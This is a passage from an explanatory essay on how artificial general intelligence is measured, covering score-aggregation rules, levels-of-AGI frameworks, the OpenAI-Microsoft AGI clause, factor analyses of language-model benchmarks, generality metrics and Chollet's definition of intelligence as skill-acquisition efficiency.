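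"Adaptation", the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback, bears directly on conceptual generality. It is one of the smallest items, worth a single point, so a system could fail it and still have an AGI score of 99%. The example is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by color, shape or number and hears only "right" or "wrong". The examiner later changes the rule without warning, and the person has to abandon a way of sorting that had worked. GPT-5 did not earn the point for adaptation.

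### When one score is zero

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight to emphasize breadth, but acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics were each worth 20 points and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 74%.

The rule for combining the scores matters even more. Suppose one system scores 50 on each of two abilities, while another scores 90 and 10. Both average 50, because an average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in the other. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, is 50 for the balanced system but 30 for the uneven one. The harmonic mean penalizes low scores more heavily and gives the uneven system 18. Counting only the weakest ability gives it 10.

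GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages of the maximum, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their average is 57, but their geometric mean is zero because one of the scores is zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the average is too forgiving, since a system that cannot remember or reason is not general however much it knows. The geometric and harmonic means have the opposite fault, because a single zero cancels all progress elsewhere. Fourati therefore averages over a whole family of rules. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, each rule has the form

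M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The generalized mean M(p) is the ordinary average when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati averages M(p) over values of p from −1 to 1 and gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

Fourati's measure separates balanced systems from uneven ones. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would have an ordinary average of 90% but would score less than 40% on this measure. However, the measure is extremely sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1 out of 100 for memory storage instead of 0, its ordinary average would have risen by a tenth of a point, while its score on Fourati's measure would have risen from 24% to about 36%. The zero was a grader's judgment, so the result should not depend on it this heavily.

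The same sensitivity explains an odd figure in Fourati's results, a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so that the formulas still work. If that number were a thousand times smaller, the geometric mean would be about 8%. The overall figure of 24% depends much less on this choice and would be about 22% with a true zero.

The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning is a weighted average of five narrower scores, including the zero for adaptation. When Fourati combined those five with a weighted geometric mean, the reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%. A longer list of abilities gives a system more chances to score zero, so anyone using a stricter rule for combining scores needs stronger reasons for including each ability.

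Fourati also supports the 24% figure by comparing it with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's grid puzzles. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%, closer to 24% than to 58%, the ordinary average Fourati used for GPT-5. This is weak evidence, because a model's score on a benchmark depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. Scores on an easier set would have been closer to the ordinary average.

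Human cases show why no simple rule works well. A blind professor would score zero for visual processing, and so would have a geometric mean of zero, which is absurd as a measure of general intelligence. Memory storage is a harder case, because losing it can leave much of a person's intelligence intact and still severely limit what they can do with it. Surgery in 1953 left an American patient, Henry Molaison, almost unable to form lasting memories of events. His scores on intelligence tests stayed normal, but he could not live independently.

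Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this problem, warning that a system with a score of 90% and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia". They recommended publishing the ability profile (a separate score for each ability) along with the total. The profile is more informative than either total, 57% or 24%. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer could set a minimum score for each ability and specify which abilities a system may lack. That rule is as much a choice as a formula is, but readers can see the choice and dispute it.

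### Levels of performance and degrees of breadth

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses percentiles to compare AI systems with people. It classifies systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general, and it defines five levels of performance instead of a single threshold.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
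|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

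A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In 2023 the best language models wrote short essays and simple programs at the competent level, but they were unreliable on mathematics and facts, so Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most earlier definitions meant.

Morris and colleagues revised the paper in September 2025, and Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even this version puts AI at the emerging level. But the revision is weak evidence about the models of 2025. It renamed the fourth level but kept the examples from 2023 and the statement that its ratings dated from September 2023.

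Morris and colleagues left open the hardest part of the measurement, which is deciding what tasks a general system has to perform and what proportion it has to pass. They expected the proportion to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They proposed a "living" benchmark, to which testers would keep adding new tasks. If testers found ordinary tasks that a system couldn't do, they would know it had not reached a given level. If they kept trying and found only obscure failures, they could treat the system as general for practical purposes. The procedure makes sense, but nobody can use it to rate a model until someone builds the benchmark.

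The classification also has only two categories of breadth. A system that had mastered every board game would be narrow, and so would one that could only play Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that regulators need to know the degree to judge how widely a system might affect society. They propose five:

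1. The system has mastered one task, such as a single game.
2. It has mastered a group of closely related tasks, such as board games.
3. It works across several domains that need different mental abilities.
4. It works across most domains of human mental work.
5. It can do every mental task that people can, in every domain.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at the first degree and Waymo's driverless cars at the second, because driving combines many related tasks. They put ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot released in 2022, at the third degree, along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later Anthropic model that could also operate a computer.

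The five degrees describe narrow systems better than two categories do, but they do little to separate language models from one another. The third degree covers everything from "several" domains to just under half of them. Whether a system has reached the fourth depends on how domains are counted. If medicine counts as one domain but each kind of office work counts separately, a system that is good with spreadsheets, email and forms covers more domains than it would if office work counted as one. The division of human work into domains can therefore affect a system's degree, just as the choice of task distribution decided the ranking of agents in Legg and Hutter's measure.

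In March 2026 a second group at Google DeepMind, again including Shane Legg, proposed a more detailed comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

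Burnell and colleagues would give a system a broad set of private tests for each of ten faculties and have outsiders check the tests and the results. A large sample of people would take the same tests under the same conditions, and the researchers would work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty. They would not combine the results into an overall average. In their view, a system that does worse than the typical person in any faculty fails to match the generality of human intelligence.

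This standard is stricter than it sounds, because most people would not meet it. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, about 1 person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. A system that passed would have more even abilities than most people, so a system could be as general as its users and still fail the test.

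The proposal is still a plan, and the profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are of invented systems. They say that good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Their list includes concept formation, as one of six kinds of learning, and the ability to switch between ways of thinking, as part of executive functions. They left out creativity as a separate faculty because judging the quality of something truly new is so subjective. The qualities closest to conceptual generality are therefore among the hardest to measure with this approach.

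### Paid work as the standard

OpenAI's charter sets the standard at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues see some merit in this standard because it concerns what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally, and money offers a possible unit of measurement. But they doubt that economic value captures all of intelligence, since artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may not have a clear price. Laws or public opposition may also prevent a capable system from being used, so they would count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

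OpenAI's charter does not specify whether physical work counts, although nursing, building and cooking make up much of the work people are paid for. The company closed its robotics division in 2021, which Morris and colleagues take as a sign that it did not mean to include physical work.

Rebecca Johnson's objection that the charter ties intelligence to wages is stronger because machines change what work is worth. Observatories and engineering firms paid people to do long calculations by hand before there were electronic computers. Hardly anyone earns a living that way now, so outperforming people at arithmetic no longer counts as outperforming them at valuable work. If an AI system took over most of today's office work, wages for that work might fall too, and the system would then get a lower score for the same work on a test based on current wages. An examiner could avoid this by fixing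 the list of jobs and their value at a particular date.

For several years, the definition of AGI also affected Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its license covered only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had reached AGI, so a declaration could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best models. The two companies reportedly also considered defining AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that definition because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions. It could also wrongly exclude a highly capable system that earned no profit because its owner gave it away.

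In October 2025 the companies removed most of the clause's effect. They agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. The panel's decision could still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. The companies rewrote their agreement again in 2026. Microsoft became free to compete directly with OpenAI, according to Sweezy (2026) in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. Malik (2026) reported in July, in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, that Microsoft also gave up exclusive access to OpenAI's models.

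The clause shows why a definition needs to be precise when money depends on it. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to resist. The phrase "most economically valuable work" was too loose to settle a dispute between them. An expert panel can decide, but its members would still have had to agree on which work to count and how to measure it.

### Which people, and with which tools

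The three research groups compare AI with different people. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, although they explain that a perfect score means mastering everything on the list, which is far more than a college degree requires. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of people fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have at least finished high school.

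These choices can change whether a system counts as "competent". Suppose a model drafts contracts better than 95% of adults but only 40% of lawyers. It is far above the median adult, but falls short of "competent" when compared with lawyers. Todd favors the comparison with skilled people because employers don't hire people at random. That is a good reason if the question is whether AI can replace workers. But as a test of general intelligence, this comparison requires more than any person could do, because nobody is an average lawyer, surgeon and translator of Japanese all at once.

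The standard set by a well-educated adult changes over time. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan points out that high school students now pass calculus classes that would have been too hard for nearly everyone a few hundred years ago, but he does not conclude that they are more intelligent than their ancestors. Calculus and probability together are worth 4 points in the AGI score, and the best-educated person alive in 1600 would have earned none of them, because nobody had yet developed either subject. Part of the score therefore measures what a culture has discovered and chosen to teach.

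In the same article, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik makes the more basic objection that general intelligence doesn't exist in people or machines, because different problems need different abilities and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, requiring one system to have all the best human abilities may mean requiring a combination that evolution never produced. An ability profile can show such trade-offs, while a single total hides them and a rule that counts only the weakest ability penalizes them.

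Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers rarely disclose how the parts work and users always get them together. They admit that, awkwardly, a better harness can then make the same model seem more intelligent, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, much as a calculator might make a person seem more intelligent. They also note that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching once the system can go online. They say the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

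Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such aids. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. A model without lasting memory can reread a very long record of its work, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. In their view, these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. Rereading the whole record becomes slow and takes a lot of computation, and it fails on projects that need weeks of accumulated context.

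This disagreement is partly about whether the method matters when the result is good. A person who keeps a careful diary can remember a meeting from last month, and few would call that an illusion. Hendrycks and colleagues also define their memory tests by what a system can do, such as recalling yesterday's conversation, so a system with good notes ought to pass them. Their practical worry is still sound, but examiners can test for it by making the task longer. If a system still works well after two months of new information, its notebook is working as memory. A longer test will also reveal whether the system gets lost after two days, which a short test can miss.

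### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a model

A test can sample a person's knowledge because of how people learn. Someone who can define 30 of 40 rare words probably knows thousands of others, since people usually pick up rare words by reading widely. If they had memorized the list the night before, their score would no longer show how large their vocabulary was. A model's score can mislead in the same way if the test questions were in its training data, a problem known as contamination.

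Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American that a machine that gets a certain score on a bar exam or college admission test will not necessarily be able to do what a person with the same score can do. Morris and colleagues have a similar doubt about psychological tests and say researchers should check whether each test suits machines before using it on them.

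The same test can measure different abilities in people and in AI models. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known reasoning test, a person looks at a grid of shapes with one missing and picks the shape that completes the pattern. Most people see the shapes without effort, so their scores mainly reflect how well they find the pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people when given the puzzles as images. When given descriptions in words, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The models could apparently find the patterns but had trouble seeing the shapes.

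Khoja and Hiscott, like Hernández-Orallo, found the same explanation plausible for ARC-AGI, because enlarging a puzzle without changing its logic made models do much worse. They concluded that GPT-5 probably lost points for reasoning because of a problem with perception. If they are right, the test understates the model's reasoning because its reasoning score partly measures perception. Describing the puzzles in words is not a perfectly fair substitute either. Whoever writes the description decides which marks count as objects and which of their features to mention, and for some puzzles that is a large part of the solution.

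To address doubts like these, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions and using similar but new ones, so that a memorized answer doesn't help. They usually treat a good result on any one dataset as necessary for having an ability but not enough to prove it. Burnell and colleagues would also vary the format of the tests for each faculty, so that a model could not do well, or badly, merely because of how one test presents its questions. These precautions would catch a model that had memorized the answers and would probably have exposed the problem with Raven's matrices early.

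Test scores would not show that a faculty predicts the same things in a model as in a person. Psychologists have spent decades checking that people's test scores predict how they do at school and at work, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to do the equivalent work for AI systems. Researchers also need to check how the tests are grouped. CHC theory puts two tests under the same ability because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other, but models learn so differently from people that their scores might not follow the same pattern.

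## Whether test scores share a common factor

Language models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, a pattern also found in people. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in classics, French, English and mathematics, and their ability to tell musical notes apart. Children who did well in one tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects seemed to have little in common. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests they have given to a large group of people.

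Spearman thought that a single general ability, which he called g, contributed to people's scores on all mental tests. AI models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, but this could be simply because some models are bigger and newer than others. The correlation is therefore not enough to show that models have a general ability too.

### How factor analysis extracts g

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means they show no such tendency. Suppose that in a large group of people, vocabulary scores correlate at 0.72 with arithmetic scores and 0.63 with puzzle scores, while arithmetic and puzzle scores correlate at 0.56. A researcher can use factor analysis to check whether one unseen quantity, or factor, would account for all three correlations.

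A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the tests share nothing except the factor, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. The square of vocabulary's loading must then be 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56, or 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance (how widely people's scores differ) that the factor accounts for. The shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, an average of 65%.

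Three tests are too few to test whether scores share a single factor, because the researcher has three loadings to choose and only three correlations to match. With ten tests, the researcher must match 45 correlations with only ten loadings, so a single factor may fit badly. If it does, researchers try two or more factors.

Many studies of AI use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) explains that this method makes no allowance for errors peculiar to one test, such as a confusing instruction. It therefore tends to give higher figures; in the example above, the first component captures 76% of the variance, compared with 65% for the factor.

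### What g does not show

Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component of people's test scores usually captures 40% to 60% of the variance. Different sets of tests give nearly the same g, and it helps predict how people do at school and work. Krakauer distinguishes g as a useful statistic from the claim that g is a single mental capacity that causes the scores.

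Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that a common factor can arise without any general capacity. Suppose each person's mind has 100 small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 36 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 0.6. A researcher would find a strong common factor even though none of the processes is general. A common factor could also arise because abilities help one another grow, as when reading improves a child's vocabulary and a better vocabulary makes reading easier.

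The g factor describes differences among people and need not correspond to a single mechanism inside each person. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, seats and engines than cheap ones, so a factor analysis of cars would find a "general quality" factor, even though no car contains a part that corresponds to it.

A common factor also doesn't show that any member of the group has broad abilities. Suppose twenty AI models take ten benchmarks, with the same models ahead on every one, but all twenty fail at everything else. Their scores on the ten benchmarks would have a very strong common factor, even though none of the models would be general.

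### From three factors to one

Two 2023 studies applied factor analysis to language models and reached different conclusions. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next piece of a text). Comprehension accounted for the most variance, 33%. The three factors overlapped, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. With so few models, the analysis fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science.

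Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample: 591 models, which remained after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 on a public leaderboard. Across 12 tests, one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They had tried to sort the tests into the broad abilities of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but the scores did not divide that way. According to Krakauer, they preferred to call what the factor measured achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than the ability to reason about something new.

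Later studies have also mostly found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Part of the gap between the two figures may come from the choice of method.

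Krakauer argues that this common factor is now breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance in scores fell from 92% among models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. But Krakauer acknowledges that the 64% figure comes from only four models. Saturation could also lower the share, because the remaining differences between models on a saturated benchmark are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with scores on other benchmarks.

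Krakauer also removed the common component from the five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialized abilities beneath the general factor, but most of the negative correlation follows from how the leftover scores are calculated. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the common component, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above expectation on one benchmark must therefore be below it on others, and five such scores will have an average correlation of about −0.25 even if they are pure noise. More informative are the positive correlations that remained, including those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions and between school arithmetic and programming.

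### Indices built on the common factor

The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in programming almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

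Epoch AI used this agreement to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. As of June 2026, the documentation lists 41 benchmarks. No model has taken all of them, and old benchmarks are too easy for new models, so a plain average would be unfair. The index instead uses the method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, on the same scale. An old model and a new one can then be compared through a middling model that shares an easy benchmark with the old one and a hard benchmark with the new one.

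The scale has no natural zero or maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and compares the index with an IQ test because both are meant to capture a broad ability. A highly specialized model may score low despite being excellent in its own field.

The index assumes that one dimension is enough to summarize models' benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* partly supports this assumption with a principal component analysis of the underlying scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and the second was much weaker and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second component were good at working as agents on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

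*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, analyzes individual questions rather than whole benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates from people's answers how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Ai2 extended the method to several abilities at once and applied it to 100 models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. The analysis had no information about what the benchmarks were for, but it separated two dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety.

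Some benchmarks had been classed in the wrong group. BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, is usually classed as a safety benchmark, but its scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. A model may do badly on BBQ because it loses track of who did what in a story, not because it is prejudiced. BenchMIRT also predicted whether a model would get a question right, without data on that model's answer to it. These predictions were correct 79% of the time, compared with 70% for predictions based on the model's average score on the benchmark.

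Ai2 chose ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks, and it warns that a different selection could produce different dimensions. A researcher who used only the six reasoning benchmarks could not have found a safety dimension. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for models from late 2026.

### Whether size and training explain the factor

Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words because they are usually older. The correlation nearly vanishes among children of the same age. Model size and release date could similarly explain correlations between language models' benchmark scores. If newer and larger models do better on everything, scores on all benchmarks will correlate, whether or not the abilities they measure are related.

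Kearns tested this with 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task, from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The models' rankings on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of parameters (its adjustable internal values), the average fell to 0.48, so size explains only part of the correlation.

Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. However, that analysis also replaces the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve without including size, the dominant factor split in almost the same way, into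 shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The split therefore seems to come from the shape of the curve, so it is weak evidence that the general factor reflects size.

Krakauer corrected for release date instead. Subtracting a steady upward trend from each benchmark's scores reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, again a modest fall. Neither correction is complete, because models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of text, and models released on the same day can differ greatly in size.

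Correcting for model size can also hide general ability, because size may be what gives a model that ability. If larger models learn better in general, subtracting the effect of size removes some of the ability the researcher wanted to detect. If the common factor disappeared completely after the correction, the models might have no general ability, or they might have a general ability that depends on size.

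Shared training data is harder to rule out. Most models learn from much the same internet text, and developers then add material for whatever their customers want. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers expect a model that can do everything.

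The distinction matters most for tasks that no developer has worked on, because models would improve at these only in the deep world. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for it. Epoch AI counts the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Companies' heavy spending on specialized training data also supports the contingent world, although they might spend the money even if the training carried over well to other tasks.

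### Capacity and generality in a single system

A common factor is calculated from a population of models, and it changes when the population does. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues proposed a measure of generality that applies to a single system. They separated capacity, which is how much a system can do, from generality, which is how its successes are distributed across levels of difficulty. A general system in this sense does nearly everything up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low.

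On a test with ten tasks at each of ten levels of difficulty, a hypothetical system called Steady solves every task up to level 5 and none above it. Another, called Patchy, solves five of the ten tasks at every level. Both solve 50 tasks, so they have the same capacity and would tie on an ordinary benchmark. But a task's difficulty is enough to predict with certainty whether Steady will solve it, whereas Patchy has a 50% chance on any task, however easy or hard.

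Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give a formula for the difference, which they credit to the 2021 paper. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks that a system solves at difficulty h. With separate levels, the spread S of its successes is given by

S² = Σ (h − m)² × ψ(h)

where m is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. Generality is 1/S, so a smaller spread means more generality. The table adds a third system, Perfect, which solves all 100 tasks.

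| System | Tasks solved | Where it succeeds | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50 | All tasks at levels 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Patchy | 50 | Half the tasks at every level | 6.4 | 0.16 |
| Perfect | 100 | All tasks at every level | 9.1 | 0.11 |

The formula rates Steady twice as general as Patchy, as it should, but it wrongly ranks Perfect last. It gives a system a lower score the more widely its successes are spread, and a system that succeeds everywhere has the widest spread. The formula works for comparing systems of equal capacity but not for ranking systems in general.

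One fix is to measure how widely the drop from success to failure is spread across levels. Steady's drop happens all at once, after level 5. Perfect's would too, if it hit a sudden limit somewhere above level 10. Patchy's drop is very spread out, because it has already lost half its success before level 1 and doesn't lose the rest until after level 10.

Difficulty also has to be defined independently of the system. Dhar and colleagues tie it to the resources that a task requires. If researchers instead used the share of people who fail a task, a system that found people's hard tasks easy and their easy tasks hard would look like Patchy, even if it followed a perfectly regular order of difficulty of its own.

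Patchy might be a specialist rather than an erratic system. Perhaps half the tasks at each level are about language and half are about images, and Patchy solves all the language tasks and none of the image tasks. Its successes would then be completely predictable from the kind of task, but not from its difficulty. A single scale of difficulty cannot distinguish such a specialist from a system that fails at random.

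### Eighteen kinds of difficulty

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 scales of difficulty. Eleven concern mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five concern fields of knowledge, and two concern other things that make a question harder, namely its volume and how unusual it is. Volume matters because ten simple additions, with a mark only if all ten are right, are harder than one but require no more mathematical skill. An unusual question can be harder because a model may have memorized a common one.

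Each scale runs from 0, for a question that makes no such demand, to "5 or above", and each level has a written description and three example questions. A language model uses these descriptions to rate every question, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's. For example, in a well-known test from child psychology, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for the marble may rate a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and called the collection ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

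A model's ability on one scale is estimated from a plot of its success rate at each level of demand. The success rate falls as demand increases, and the ability is roughly the level at which the model has an even chance of success. The model's ability profile consists of eighteen such numbers. Unlike a factor score, the profile does not change when other models are added to the comparison or removed from it.

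Zhou and colleagues give a simplified example with four scales. A system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability, 2.25, is well above the average demand, 1.25, so a single overall score would suggest success. But the profile, which compares each scale separately, predicts failure because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. The profile also shows which ability the system would have to improve.

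Across 15 language models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics, abstraction and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. This helps explain how a common factor could be strong for years and then weaken. When developers improved models mainly by making them bigger, most scores would rise together, but training for reasoning raises some abilities much more than others.

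Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each model to estimate the chance that the model would answer a question correctly, given the question's 18 demand levels and how hard the answer is to guess. These programs predicted better than ones that worked from the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks left out of their training. Predicting results on unseen tasks and benchmarks is harder than what BenchMIRT did, which was to predict results on new questions from benchmarks it had already analyzed. The profile can also be used to estimate a model's chance of success on a particular question, whereas an average doesn't distinguish between questions. For example, DeepSeek-R1's average of 79.8% on a mathematics competition doesn't show how its chance of success differed between the easiest problem and the hardest.

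People chose the scales in advance. *ADELE technical blog* defends this choice by arguing that factor analysis needs tests that cover most of the relevant abilities, and it attributes the conflicting factors of 2023 to a failure to meet such conditions. Fixed scales avoid the conflict, but they can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to include. The method also works on separate questions with answers to mark, so it is unclear how well it would predict success on a project that takes a model several days.

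### Whether to drop "intelligence"

Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to measure generality and stop talking about intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence: that a good system should handle many kinds of task, that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property inside the system that explains its scores. They argue that evaluators need only the first.

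To illustrate, they imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three games. The second decides that only handball and badminton matter, and ends up with a robot that can't play polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence", although the three games call for conflicting adjustments. The first engineer gets a versatile robot without having to decide whether athletic intelligence exists.

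The likely objection to Dhar and colleagues is that intelligence must be real, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. They reply, much as Thomson did, that tasks with overlapping demands can produce the same correlations. They also found that models' scores on ARC-AGI, Chollet's grid puzzles, poorly predicted which models people preferred in blind comparisons. But people may prefer a chatbot for its tone, so this finding is weak evidence about whether intelligence is real.

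They argue more convincingly against treating intelligence as an explanation than for replacing it with generality. They define generality in two ways, as a system's average performance over a range of tasks and as the inverse of the spread in its performance. Steady and Patchy have the same average but different spreads, and Perfect has the highest average but the lowest generality by the second definition. The average also depends on which tasks are chosen, and using the word "generality" instead of "intelligence" doesn't settle that choice.

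Dropping the word would also leave out part of what many people mean by it. A system that had practiced every task in the range could have the same average and spread of scores as one that had worked out each task on the spot. The two would differ only in how they did on tasks from outside the range and how much help they needed to learn them.

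## Measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced ARC-AGI, François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. He argues that tests should measure this efficiency rather than skill alone, because a developer can give a system almost any amount of skill through built-in knowledge or training data.

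The latest version of ARC-AGI measures how efficiently a system learns by counting moves. AI systems and people play games without instructions, and the score depends on how many moves each needs to win. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By November, one model had scored 100%. Part of the rise came from a change in what the test software let the models remember, and outsiders cannot tell how much the models had been trained on similar games.

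### How developers buy skill

One way to make a system skilled at a task is to build in the knowledge it needs. If an engineer works out the answer to an intelligence test question and writes a program that prints it, the correct answer reflects the engineer's intelligence, not the program's. Chollet sees Deep Blue the same way, because its makers had already done the thinking that its chess required.

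The other way is to add data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game in a table, with a good move for each. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and copy the move. With enough entries it would play very well, but more entries would never make it better at learning a different game.

Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top players, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

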